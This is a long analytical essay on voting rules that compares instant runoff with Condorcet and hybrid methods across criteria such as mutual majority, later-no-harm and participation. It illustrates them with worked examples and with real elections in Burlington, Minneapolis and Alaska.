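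In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2019) worked out how large a majority must be to prevent such a result. When a majority prefers three candidates to all the others, minimax is certain to elect one of the three only if that majority includes more than two thirds of the voters. W then gets less than a third of the vote against each of them. At least one of the three is the favourite among them for a third or more of all voters, so that candidate gets at least a third of the vote in every contest and has a better worst result than W. With a smaller majority, W can still win. If 64 of the 100 voters ranked W last and everyone ordered X, Y and Z as before, minimax would elect W, who would have 36 votes in each contest, while each of the others would have 35 or fewer in their worst one.

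A method that elects only members of the top cycle can't elect W. The top cycle is the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it. If a majority ranks every member of a group above everyone else, each member of that group also beats everyone outside it. The top cycle must lie inside the majority's group, because otherwise each group would contain someone the other lacked, and those two candidates would have to beat each other, which is impossible. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, notes this implication and shows that Black's method, which can elect candidates outside the top cycle, violates the mutual majority criterion.

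Ranked pairs and Baldwin's method therefore meet all three criteria. Two people who disagree about whether C is the majority's choice in the 40-35-25 election could both accept one of these rules if neither asks for more than an absolute, mutual or pairwise majority.

### The conflict with a mandate

People who want the winner to have a mandate ask for more. A very modest version of their demand is that, with three or more candidates, the one with the fewest first preferences must not win. Instant runoff meets this condition, except when there are ties, because it eliminates that candidate first. But in the 40-35-25 election, C has the fewest first preferences and is also the Condorcet winner, so no rule can meet both this condition and the Condorcet criterion.

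A rule that requires the winner to have a minimum share of first preferences, however small, conflicts with the Condorcet criterion. In the earlier election, 99 voters split their first preferences equally among P, Q and R, and all ranked X second. X was the Condorcet winner but had no first preferences, so any minimum above zero would exclude X.

A minimum share can conflict with the mutual majority criterion too. In the example where the 54 voters in the majority split evenly among three candidates, a minimum of 20 per cent would disqualify all three, although the criterion requires one of them to win. Supporters of instant runoff, which would elect one of the three, therefore also have a reason to avoid fixed minimums.

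Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, which answers Riker's objection about them, but the objection about mandates remains. The conflict with a mandate arises in the 40-35-25 election, where preferences are single-peaked. When the candidates stand on a line, the Condorcet winner is the middle voter's favourite and so has at least one first preference. X could not have none, as in the earlier example, because X would have to stand next to P, Q and R, and a candidate on a line has at most two neighbours. But a Condorcet winner can have only one first preference. If 50 voters rank A first, 50 rank B first and one ranks C first, with C in the middle, C beats each of the others by 51 to 50.

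A weaker condition about first preferences is compatible with the Condorcet criterion. It requires that a candidate not win if more ballots rank some rival first than mention that candidate at all. Woodall thinks any real election should satisfy it. A Condorcet winner always meets this condition, because more voters prefer the Condorcet winner to any given rival than the reverse, and those who prefer the rival include everyone who ranks the rival first.

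Some Condorcet methods break even this condition when there is a cycle. *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (Woodall, 1996) describes an election in which 11 voters rank X first and Y second, seven rank only Y, and 12 rank only Z. X beats Y by 11 to 7, Y beats Z by 18 to 12, and Z beats X by 12 to 11. Minimax elects X, whom only 11 voters rank, although 12 rank Z first. Woodall thinks how serious this is depends on what voters mean by leaving candidates unranked. If Z's voters are indifferent between X and Y, it matters little, but if they definitely don't want X, Z has more support. The condition is a poor substitute for a mandate because it rules out nobody when everyone ranks every candidate.

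### When a lower ranking hurts a higher one

Voters might also want to be sure that naming a second choice won't hurt their first. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, introduced later-no-harm, which requires that adding a lower preference to a ballot not harm a candidate already on it. Bucklin voting fails this condition, but instant runoff satisfies it because officials don't look at a lower preference until they have eliminated every candidate above it.

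No Condorcet method satisfies later-no-harm. Woodall's proof uses 15 voters, nine of whom rank only one candidate.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | none | none |
| 3 | Y | none | none |
| 3 | Z | none | none |
| 2 | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Z |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, each by 7 to 5. Suppose the rule elects X. If the three voters who ranked only X add Y second and Z third, Y still beats X by 7 to 5 and also beats Z by 8 to 7. Y is now the Condorcet winner and must win, so X loses because three of X's supporters completed their ballots. If the rule elects Y or Z instead, that candidate's supporters can cause the same kind of defeat. If it declares a tie, Woodall changes the numbers slightly to break the tie and then applies the same argument.

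A similar problem arises when everyone ranks all the candidates. Warren, a council member of the Electoral Reform Society, describes an election with 99 voters in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 50 to 49. If the rule elects A, a voter who ranked the candidates A, C, B could have made B the Condorcet winner by ranking them A, B, C. Swapping the other two candidates would have made the voter's favourite lose.

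Ranking more candidates can make a winning candidate the voter already ranked lose only if that candidate was not the Condorcet winner. A ballot that ranks X and leaves Y and Z blank already counts for X against both. Ranking Y and Z below X changes the comparison between Y and Z but not X's results, so if X was the Condorcet winner before, X still is. If cycles are as rare on real ballots as in surveys, this harm would seldom occur.

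But the example also shows how voters could gain by leaving blanks. If all three of those voters complete their ballots, Y is the Condorcet winner. If they rank only X, they create a cycle that X might win. Voters can suspect that giving a second preference could make their favourite lose, even without knowing the exact totals, and this could lead many of them to rank only one candidate.

Under instant runoff, adding a lower preference to a ballot can neither harm the candidates already ranked on it (later-no-harm) nor help them (later-no-help). Woodall proved that no monotonic rule can meet both conditions and the mutual majority criterion. Instant runoff meets all three, so in some elections the winner would lose if some voters ranked them higher. This happened to Peltola in the altered version of the Alaska election. Any redesign of instant runoff that prevented such cases would give up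 one of the other three properties.

### Voters who would do better to stay at home

A voting rule satisfies participation if no voter gets a worse result by voting honestly than by staying at home. Instant runoff fails this condition. In Alaska, Palin supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola got a worse result by voting than they would have by staying at home. The social choice theorists Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams called this failure the no-show paradox.

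In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four candidates and at least 25 voters, every Condorcet method is subject to the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a worse result by voting than by staying home. Later work reduced the number of voters to 21. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) showed that the minimum is 12.

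Brandt and colleagues wrote the question as a long logical formula and used a computer to search for a rule that satisfied both conditions. Treating every set of ballots separately would have required more than 400 billion variables for seven voters, so they searched only rules that depend on head-to-head margins. With 12 voters, no such rule exists, and they turned the computer's output into a short proof that covers other rules too. With 11 voters and four candidates, the search found a rule that satisfies both conditions. It always elects a member of the top cycle and is compatible with minimax in 99.8 per cent of cases.

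Some methods can fail with even fewer voters. Minimax can fail with seven voters and four candidates. The method that chooses the ranking with the most pairwise agreement, which Risse and Young defend for different reasons, can fail with four voters. Suppose that four voters have these rankings.

| Voter | First preference | Second preference | Third preference | Fourth preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
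| First | W | X | Y | Z |
| Second | X | Y | Z | W |
| Third | Y | Z | W | X |
| Fourth | Z | W | X | Y |

The four candidates are in exactly the same position, so the method needs a tie-break. Suppose the tie-break elects Z, the last choice of the voter with the ranking W, X, Y, Z. If that voter stays at home, the ranking Y, Z, W, X agrees with 12 of the 18 remaining pairwise judgments and no other ranking agrees with more than 11, so Y wins, whom the absent voter prefers to Z. Whoever wins the tie-break, the voter who ranks that candidate last would do better not to vote.

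All these results require at least four candidates. Moulin showed that with three, minimax satisfies participation if ties are broken in a fixed order. Ranked pairs and the method of most pairwise agreement choose the same winner as minimax in a three-candidate cycle, apart from ties, so they satisfy it too. Instant runoff can fail participation with three candidates, so the criterion favours these Condorcet methods in a contest like the 40-35-25 election. With four or more candidates, both kinds of rule can fail, so participation favours neither unless one fails much more often. The proofs show only that failure is possible, not how often it happens.

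Participation and the mutual majority criterion are compatible, since Woodall devised a rule that meets both, called descending acquiescing coalitions. A voter acquiesces to a group if they rank nobody outside it above anyone in it. Officials start with the group that has the most acquiescing voters and strike out everyone who isn't in it. They then do the same with the next group, skipping any that would leave no candidates. In the 40-35-25 election, 60 voters acquiesce to B and C, which strikes out A. Then 40 acquiesce to A and C, which strikes out B and leaves C as the winner. In some other elections the Condorcet winner loses, and the rule also fails later-no-harm. Woodall still preferred it to instant runoff, as long as a computer does the counting.

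### Groups that can see how to gain

Miller remarks that every procedure for three or more candidates is open to manipulation, but this doesn't show how easily voters could recognise an opportunity. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) consider groups whose members know each other's preferences but not how anyone else will vote. Such a group can work out which results are possible if it votes honestly and which are possible if it votes falsely in a particular way.

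They call the false vote an obvious manipulation if honest voting could lead to a result that every member ranks below every possible result of the false vote, or if the false vote could lead to a result that every member ranks above every possible result of honest voting.

Arribillaga and colleagues proved that every rule meeting the majority criterion allows such a manipulation if there are at least three voters and at least three candidates, except when there are exactly four voters and three candidates. These rules include plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet method.

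Foley and Maskin's cycle shows why. Its voters form three groups, any two of which make up a majority. Whoever wins, two of the groups prefer the same other candidate. If those two groups vote honestly, the winner they like less could still be elected, but if they all rank the candidate they prefer first, that candidate is certain to win. Four voters can't form three such groups, and with four voters the Borda count elects every Condorcet winner and allows no obvious manipulation.

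Under these rules, no group with fewer than half of the voters can manipulate obviously, because the other voters could elect any candidate by all ranking that candidate first. In an electorate of 99, the smallest group that can manipulate obviously has 50 members.

This does not seem a serious objection to majority rule, because more than half of the voters are using their votes to elect someone they all prefer to the candidate who would otherwise win. The theorem also gives no reason to choose one majority rule over another, though under a Condorcet method a majority can gain in this way only when there is no Condorcet winner.

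### Hybrids of pairwise voting and instant runoff

Some Condorcet methods use first preferences only when there is a cycle. Green-Armytage's four hybrid methods do this in different ways.

| Method | Procedure when there is no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Woodall | Hold an ordinary instant runoff and elect the member of the top cycle who lasts longest |
| Benham | Remove the candidate with the fewest first preferences, and repeat until someone beats all the remaining candidates |
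| Smith-AV | Remove everyone outside the top cycle, then hold an instant runoff |
| Tideman | Remove everyone outside the top cycle, then the candidate with the fewest first preferences, and repeat both steps |

With three candidates the methods give the same result, but adding minor candidates can make their results differ. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, six voters rank the candidates D, A, B, C; five rank them B, C, A, D; and four rank them C, A, B, D. A, B and C form a cycle, and D loses to all of them by 9 to 6.

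Benham's method removes A, who has no first preferences, and then elects B, who beats both C and D. Smith-AV removes D first, which gives A six votes. It then removes C, and A beats B by 10 to 5. Unlike Benham's method, Smith-AV credits A with the six voters who prefer A to every other serious contender but rank D, a hopeless candidate, first. Smith-AV and Tideman's method therefore come closer to measuring core support.

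The evidence that the hybrids are hard to manipulate comes from simulations. Green-Armytage generated 10,000 elections with 99 voters and four candidates, placing voters and candidates at random in a space with two political dimensions. He checked whether a group of voters could elect a candidate they preferred to the original winner if they all cast the same false ballot.

| Method | Elections open to manipulation |
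|---|---|
| Woodall and Benham | 10.4% |
| Smith-AV and Tideman | 10.7% |
| Instant runoff | 11.9% |
| Minimax | 35.8% |
| Ranked pairs | 35.9% |
| Plurality | 49.2% |
| Borda count | 73.4% |

These figures are minimums, since a group could also split its votes between different false ballots. The positions of the simulated voters are artificial too, but the hybrids and instant runoff did best in all the spatial simulations.

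The hybrids resist a common tactic, which is to rank the Condorcet winner below a candidate the voter likes even less. With three candidates, this might create a cycle, but it leaves first preferences unchanged. The Condorcet winner reaches the last two unless they have the fewest first preferences. If the other remaining candidate is the one the tactical voters want, the Condorcet winner still beats them. Otherwise, the candidate those voters want has already been eliminated. The tactic can therefore work only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first preferences.

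C is in that position in the 40-35-25 election. If B's 35 supporters falsely rank A second and C last, they create a cycle. A hybrid then removes C, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Under minimax, the same tactic would elect A, whom B's supporters like least. The hybrids also don't protect Bloomberg in Maskin and Robinette's example, because Sanders's supporters can create a cycle and Bloomberg has the fewest first preferences. A Condorcet winner with little core support therefore wins under a hybrid if everyone votes sincerely, but may lose if some people vote strategically.

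The hybrids also share some of instant runoff's faults. Suppose that 11 voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z; ten rank them Y, Z, X; and 12 rank them Z, X, Y. There is a cycle, so a hybrid removes Y, who has the fewest first preferences, and elects Z, who beats X by 22 to 11. If two of the 11 voters move Z from last place to first, the hybrid instead removes X, who now has only nine first preferences. Y then beats Z by 19 to 14, so Z loses because of the added support.

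The no-show paradox can also occur under a hybrid with only three candidates.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

In an election with 11 voters, X beats Y by 6 to 5, Y beats Z by 7 to 4, and Z beats X by 7 to 4. A hybrid removes Y and elects Z. If two of the four voters who rank Z last stayed home, Y would beat both rivals by 5 to 4, and those two would get their second choice instead of their third. Minimax and ranked pairs elect Y whether or not those two vote. Choosing between ranked pairs and a hybrid therefore partly means choosing between avoiding this paradox in three-way contests and making strategic voting harder.

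### Minimum shares and weighted rankings

A hybrid still elects a Condorcet winner even if that candidate has almost no first preferences. Anyone who finds that unacceptable could require the Condorcet winner to have a minimum share of first preferences, and use instant runoff when the candidate falls short. In the 40-35-25 election, C would win with a minimum of 20 per cent, but a minimum of 30 per cent would lead to an instant runoff, which B would win.

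Such a rule meets the majority and mutual majority criteria, but the range of useful minimums is narrow. Morton proved that instant runoff elects any Condorcet winner with more than a third of the votes, so a minimum above one third would never change its result. A lower minimum makes the winner depend on how many similar candidates stand. If the minimum is 20 per cent and a newcomer takes ten of C's 25 first preferences, C no longer qualifies and B wins, even if all ten voters rank C second. Using core support might solve this, but officials would need a rule for deciding which candidates are serious.

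*Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (Phung and Hamel, 2023) studies a rule that gives extra weight to high rankings without a fixed cut-off. The rule extends the method of most pairwise agreement by considering groups of three candidates as well as pairs. For each pair or trio, a proposed ranking agrees with a voter if both have the same candidate on top. The rule chooses the ranking with the most agreements in total.

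With three candidates, this amounts to adding a ranking's pairwise agreements to the first preferences of its top candidate. In the 40-35-25 election, the ranking C, B, A has 185 pairwise agreements and C has 25 first preferences, for a total of 210. No other ranking has more than 190, so C wins.

C does much worse in Dennis's example, in which 49 voters rank A first, 48 rank B first and three rank C first, with C second on all the other ballots. Suppose C's three supporters put B second. The ranking A, C, B has 199 agreements and B, C, A has 198, while the best ranking with C first has only 157. Under this rule, then, 25 first preferences are enough for C but three are not, which is roughly what a supporter of mandates might want. But the winner is A, who loses to both B and C by 51 to 49, so the rule has replaced a Condorcet winner with a Condorcet loser.

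Phung and Hamel prove that the rule always meets the majority criterion and always elects any candidate who wins at least three quarters of the vote against every rival. A candidate who wins only two thirds against every rival can still lose. The rule also doesn't guarantee a mandate. If five candidates each have 20 first preferences and all 100 voters rank X second, X beats each of them by 80 to 20, so the rule elects X even though no voter ranks X first.

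### How much power a majority has

Kondratev and Nesterov measure how close a rule comes to meeting the mutual majority criterion. Suppose a group of voters all rank the same *k* candidates above the others, in any order. The measure is the share of the electorate that the group must exceed to guarantee that one of these candidates wins. The table gives that share for the worst case, with any number of other candidates.

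| Rule | Two favoured candidates | Three | Four | General formula for *k* > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| Two-round system | 50% | 60% | 67% | the larger of 1/2 and *k*/(*k* + 2) |
| Minimax | 50% | 67% | 75% | (*k* − 1)/*k* |
| Plurality | 67% | 75% | 80% | *k*/(*k* + 1) |
| Black's method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The formula for plurality comes from splitting the group's votes as evenly as possible among its *k* candidates. If more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the voters support those candidates, at least one of them must get more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the vote, and no other candidate can get that much. In the 40-35-25 election, 60 voters favour B and C, which is less than the two thirds that would guarantee a win for one of them under plurality, and A wins.

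A party can use the same figures to decide how many candidates to nominate. If 58 per cent of voters loyally support it, it could safely run two candidates in a two-round election but not three. Under plurality it could safely run only one. The figure for Black's method applies to elections with very many other candidates. With two favoured candidates and two others, a majority above 62.5 per cent is enough.

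Kondratev and Nesterov recommend instant runoff to societies that want majorities to be powerful and Black's method to those that want to protect minorities. But their measure rates ranked pairs and the hybrids as highly as instant runoff because, as they acknowledge, every rule that meets the mutual majority criterion gets the same score. The measure can show that plurality gives a divided majority too little power, but not whether B or C should win once the majority has ruled out A.

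The table below compares the rules, ignoring ties. The column on first preferences applies to elections with three or more candidates. "Three only" means the rule satisfies participation with three candidates but not with four or more.

| Rule | Majority criterion | Mutual majority criterion | Condorcet criterion | Winner never has the fewest first preferences | Later-no-harm | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
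| Plurality | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-round system | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Descending acquiescing coalitions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Black's method | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Three only |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Three only |
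| The four hybrids | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

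## How often the senses disagree in real elections, and what follows

A voting rule that can violate a criterion may hardly ever do so in real elections. Researchers can check how often it does by using ranked ballots to work out head-to-head results that officials never counted.

### Counting the disagreements

In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) analysed the ballots from 182 instant-runoff elections, most of them for mayor or city council. They included only elections in which nobody had more than half of the first preferences, since instant runoff and Condorcet methods always agree when somebody does. One election had no Condorcet winner. Instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of the other 181. The exceptions were Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's August 2022 House election.

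Instant runoff therefore failed to elect a Condorcet winner in 1.1 per cent of the 181 elections. The rate would be lower if the count included elections that someone won on first preferences, of which Graham-Squire and McCune think there were easily another 100. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 181 elections were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 4 per cent.

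Foley and Maskin count 185 American elections, two of which had no Condorcet winner. One was for the Minneapolis city council and the other for a school director in Oakland. The 538 American elections collected in *BallotRank* (2026) also include two without a Condorcet winner.

The main evidence from outside the United States comes from the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who studied elections in New South Wales, Australia, between 2015 and 2023. In 155 of them, no candidate had a majority of first preferences. Foley and Maskin report that one of the 155, a mayoral race, had no Condorcet winner, whereas *BallotRank* reports no such election in Stephanopoulos's Australian data. In his abstract, posted on the Election Law Blog, Stephanopoulos concludes that instant runoff "almost always" elects the Condorcet winner. This agrees with the American results, but the abstract gives no rate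 to compare with 1.1 per cent.

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 to 2022 (Graham-Squire and McCune) | 182 | 1 |
| United States (*BallotRank*) | 538 | 2 |
| New South Wales, 2015 to 2023 (Foley and Maskin) | 155 | 1 |
| Scottish councils (*BallotRank*) | 1,070 | 14 |

The Scottish elections are less comparable because most fill three or four seats, and a party may run several candidates. Still, 98.7 per cent of them had a Condorcet winner. These counts fit the survey evidence of Barbaro and Kurella, who found almost no cycles in national elections.

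Results are more mixed in votes outside politics. Foley and Maskin cite 87 leadership elections in British organisations, mainly trade unions, and 12 for president of the American Psychological Association, all of which had a Condorcet winner. But *BallotRank* reports a Condorcet winner in only 74 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free website for ranked voting. These polls vary widely in how many voters and options they have, and a small group can easily tie between two options, which may leave it without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. The rarity of cycles in public elections therefore doesn't show that they are rare in every group that votes.

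The largest comparison covers about 4,000 real elections, roughly half of them political. According to the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, instant runoff and Condorcet methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time", so the choice between them would make little practical difference.

That agreement doesn't extend to plurality. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the last three candidates were Bunney with 118,690 votes, McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with 77,417. Bunney would have won under plurality if only those three had stood. McCarthy beat Bunney in the instant runoff by 136,346 to 132,292 and would also have beaten Goings, by 119,583 to 105,078. McCarthy therefore wins whether lower preferences are counted by transferring them or in head-to-head contests, and Bunney wins only if they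 are ignored.

### A real cycle in Minneapolis

In Graham-Squire and McCune's data, only the 2021 election for the Ward 2 council seat in Minneapolis had no Condorcet winner. With three candidates left, Arab had 3,236 votes, Worlobah 2,879 and Gordon 2,800. The ballots give these head-to-head results:

| Contest | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Arab and Gordon | Arab, 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 |
| Gordon and Worlobah | Gordon, 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
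| Worlobah and Arab | Worlobah, 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |

Instant runoff eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah. The hybrids of instant runoff and pairwise voting would have done the same, but minimax and ranked pairs would have elected Arab, whose only defeat was by 19 votes. The winner would therefore have depended on the completion method, a choice Foley and Maskin consider unimportant because cycles are so rare.

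The cycle would also have disappeared if ten voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed the two, making Arab the Condorcet winner. Each of the three majorities included fewer than half of the 8,915 voters who ranked at least one of these candidates. The ward was almost evenly divided, and many voters expressed no preference between some of the candidates. This is a simpler explanation of the cycle than Riker's view that a cycle shows there is no majority will to discover.

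### Winners without half of all the ballots

Disagreement is much more common when a majority means more than half of everyone who voted. Graham-Squire and McCune continued each count until two candidates remained and compared the winner's total with the number of ballots cast. In 95 of the 182 elections, the winner had less than half.

Some of these winners fell short because the rules stopped voters from ranking more candidates. Minneapolis, for example, allows only three rankings no matter how many candidates run. Graham-Squire and McCune separated elections that let voters rank every candidate from those that didn't.

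| | Voters could rank everyone | Voters could not |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 110 | 72 |
| Winner had less than half of all ballots | 38 (35%) | 57 (79%) |
| Average share of those winners | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Lowest share | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The lowest share was in a 2010 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, where fewer than a quarter of voters ranked the winner above the other finalist. Removing the limit on rankings would probably help, but more than a third of the winners lacked a majority even where there was no effective limit. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if enough voters care about only one or two candidates, no voting method can find someone whom a majority supports. They still advise campaigners for instant runoff to be more careful about promising majority winners.

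A Condorcet method would face the same difficulty, because a ballot that ranks neither of two candidates can't add to a majority for either. When instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner, that candidate's final-round total is also their head-to-head total against the other finalist. Most of the 95 winners were therefore Condorcet winners who were ranked above at least one opponent on fewer than half of all ballots.

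### Burlington's 2009 election for mayor

Burlington, Vermont's largest city, has three established parties, according to Slatky. In 2009 the incumbent mayor, Bob Kiss of the Progressive Party, faced Democrat Andy Montroll, Republican Kurt Wright, and two minor candidates. The table shows the ballots after officials removed the minor candidates.

| First preference | Second preference | Third preference | Ballots |
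|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Montroll | Kiss | 1,513 |
| Wright | Kiss | Montroll | 495 |
| Wright | none | none | 1,289 |
| Kiss | Montroll | Wright | 2,043 |
| Kiss | Wright | Montroll | 371 |
| Kiss | none | none | 568 |
| Montroll | Kiss | Wright | 1,332 |
| Montroll | Wright | Kiss | 767 |
| Montroll | none | none | 455 |

In the official count, Wright had 3,294 votes at this stage, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. (The ballots in the table give Wright three more and Kiss one more.) Officials eliminated Montroll, more of his ballots went to Kiss than to Wright, and Kiss won.

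Burlington's election was a real example of the 40-35-25 case, with Wright as A, Kiss as B and Montroll as C. Plurality among the three would have elected Wright, instant runoff elected Kiss, and a Condorcet method would have elected Montroll. In Alaska, plurality and instant runoff both favoured Peltola.

| Contest | Result | Winner's share of ballots with a preference | Winner's share of all 8,833 ballots |
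|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll and Kiss | Montroll, 4,067 to 3,477 | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| Montroll and Wright | Montroll, 4,597 to 3,668 | 55.6% | 52.0% |
| Kiss and Wright | Kiss, 4,314 to 4,064 | 51.5% | 48.8% |

Montroll's majority over Kiss depends on leaving out the 1,289 people who ranked only Wright. Montroll needed 350 of them, or 27 per cent, to reach half of all the ballots. Among Wright's other supporters, 75 per cent preferred Montroll to Kiss, so Montroll would probably have passed half if everyone had ranked all three candidates. Kiss's majority over Wright also depends on leaving out people who ranked neither of them, and Kiss too would probably have passed half if everyone had ranked all three.

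Kiss's lead of 428 votes over Montroll is a weak reason to say that only Kiss had a mandate. Supporters of the mandate view can point out that Montroll had only 29 per cent of the first preferences, but Kiss had just 34 per cent.

Wright's supporters had the most reason to regret how they voted. Of his voters, 1,513 ranked Montroll second and Kiss last, and by ranking their favourite first they helped to elect Kiss. If 372 of them had put Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated with one vote fewer than Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss.

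Extra support could also have made the winner, Kiss, lose this election. Graham-Squire and McCune describe a scenario in which 750 of Wright's voters move Kiss into first place. Of these, 450 had ranked only Wright and 300 had ranked Kiss second. Wright would then have had 2,547 votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and would have been eliminated. Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

Burlington repealed instant runoff in 2010, though it later brought the system back. Critics of instant runoff often cite the repeal as a rejection of a result that went against the majority. But the usual alternatives would not have elected Montroll either. He was third on first preferences, so plurality would have elected Wright, and a two-round system would have sent Wright and Kiss to a second round. Voters who thought Wright should have won because he led on first preferences had as much reason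 to support the repeal as those who thought Montroll should have won.

### How weak the winner can be

A disagreement matters less if the person elected also has a good claim to the office. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, studied how often instant runoff elects the weakest of three candidates. Ties aside, it never elects the Condorcet loser or the candidate with the fewest first preferences, so they used other measures of weakness, including the fewest Borda points and the most last-place rankings.

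They first calculated the chances for large electorates with no political structure. In one model, each voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random. The winner has the fewest Borda points 2.8 per cent of the time and the most last places 7.2 per cent of the time. In the other model, every way of dividing the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely, and the figures are 1.8 and 6.4 per cent.

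If three candidates stand on a line and every voter ranks them all, instant runoff can't elect the candidate with the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so one of the outer two must be last on at least half of the ballots. Leaving ties aside, more than half of the voters prefer each rival to that candidate, who would therefore lose a final round against either one. In the 40-35-25 election, 60 voters rank A last and 40 rank B last, and instant runoff elects B.

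McCune and Wilson also simulated voters spread along a line or across a plane, some of them in separate camps. The chance of electing the weakest candidate was at most 5 per cent in most of their models. It exceeded 20 per cent in some models with an extremely polarized electorate, when the weakest candidate was defined as the one furthest from the voters on average. Wins by the weakest candidate were uncommon in real elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland.

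When instant runoff doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, it usually elects a respectable second choice. In both Burlington and Alaska, the winner would have beaten the other major candidate head-to-head. This reduces the harm but doesn't resolve the objection that 4,067 people in Burlington preferred Montroll to Kiss.

### Candidates who did not run

Foley and Maskin argue that ballot counts make instant runoff look better than it is, because the counts include only candidates who ran. A centrist who expects to come third under plurality or instant runoff has little reason to run, so the counts omit many Condorcet winners who would have lost if they had run. Their examples are Rob Portman in Ohio in 2022, and Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, senators who did not seek re-election in 2024. They predict that many centrists like them would run under a Condorcet method.

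They illustrate the argument with a new version of Foley's imagined Ohio contest, in which Portman runs as an independent against Vance and Ryan.

| Percentage of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Vance | Portman | Ryan |
| 38 | Ryan | Portman | Vance |
| 9 | Portman | Vance | Ryan |
| 7 | Portman | Ryan | Vance |

Portman has 16 per cent of first preferences, and instant runoff eliminates him and elects Vance. Yet head to head, Portman beats Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 62 to 38.

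Foley and Maskin call these figures "an educated guess", and the result depends on the details. Foley's earlier version gave Portman 25 per cent of first preferences and a lead over Vance of 30 points instead of eight. In the newer version, Portman's lead over Vance depends on Ryan's supporters, who are 38 per cent of voters, ranking Portman second. If more than 8 per cent of all voters ranked only Ryan, Vance would become the Condorcet winner. In Alaska, 31 per cent of Peltola's supporters ranked only her. The same rate among Ryan's supporters in Ohio would have put Vance ahead of Portman by 46 to 42, though Portman would still have won easily under Foley's earlier guess.

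The general point doesn't depend on Ohio, because candidates consider their chances before they run and voting rules affect those chances. *Robust Electoral Competition* (Atkinson and Ganz 2024) develops this idea in theory, arguing that Condorcet voting would put more competitive pressure on candidates to represent voters. Alaska also provides a little evidence. Its nonpartisan primary lets several candidates from one party reach the general election, and one of the two American cases in which instant runoff passed over a Condorcet winner happened there. But that was only one of the 13 Alaska elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's data.

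The argument also leaves the size of the effect unknown. New centrists might lose or split the centrist vote. Existing parties might respond by nominating more moderate candidates, who could then win under any of the rules. Foley and Maskin themselves say it is an open question whether voters' preferences would still line up from left to right if Condorcet voting were adopted. Their reply is still a good reason not to treat 1.1 per cent as the rate at which the rules would disagree under a different system.

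### Would Condorcet winners be more moderate?

Unlike ballot counts, simulations can vary the candidates. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, to place voters on a line, and found that Condorcet winners were much closer to the middle voter than instant-runoff winners were. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether this held when voters behaved less perfectly.

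McCune and colleagues built an electorate of 100,001 voters for each state and the District of Columbia, using respondents' descriptions of themselves as liberal or conservative. They picked three or four voters at random to be the candidates, had the others rank them by ideological distance, and repeated this 100,000 times. In the ideal version, everybody votes, ranks every candidate and knows each candidate's exact position.

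The version McCune and colleagues call "most realistic" changes all three assumptions. On a line one unit long, voters take part only if a candidate is within 0.14 of them. In four-candidate elections they rank only candidates within 0.26, and they can misjudge a candidate's position by up to 0.14. McCune and colleagues chose the ranking cut-off so that about a third of ballots would name only one candidate, as in real American elections. The table gives results for four candidates and an electorate with two main camps.

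| Model | Condorcet winner's average distance from the middle voter | Instant-runoff winner's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Ideal, but voters rank only nearby candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
| Most realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

The gap closes mainly because Condorcet winners become less moderate, and that happens mainly because some voters don't rank every candidate. Centrists rely on second preferences from both sides, so incomplete ballots hurt them most. In the 40-35-25 election, if 31 of A's 40 supporters ranked only A, the centrist C would lose to B by 35 to 34. B, the instant-runoff winner, would then also be the Condorcet winner.

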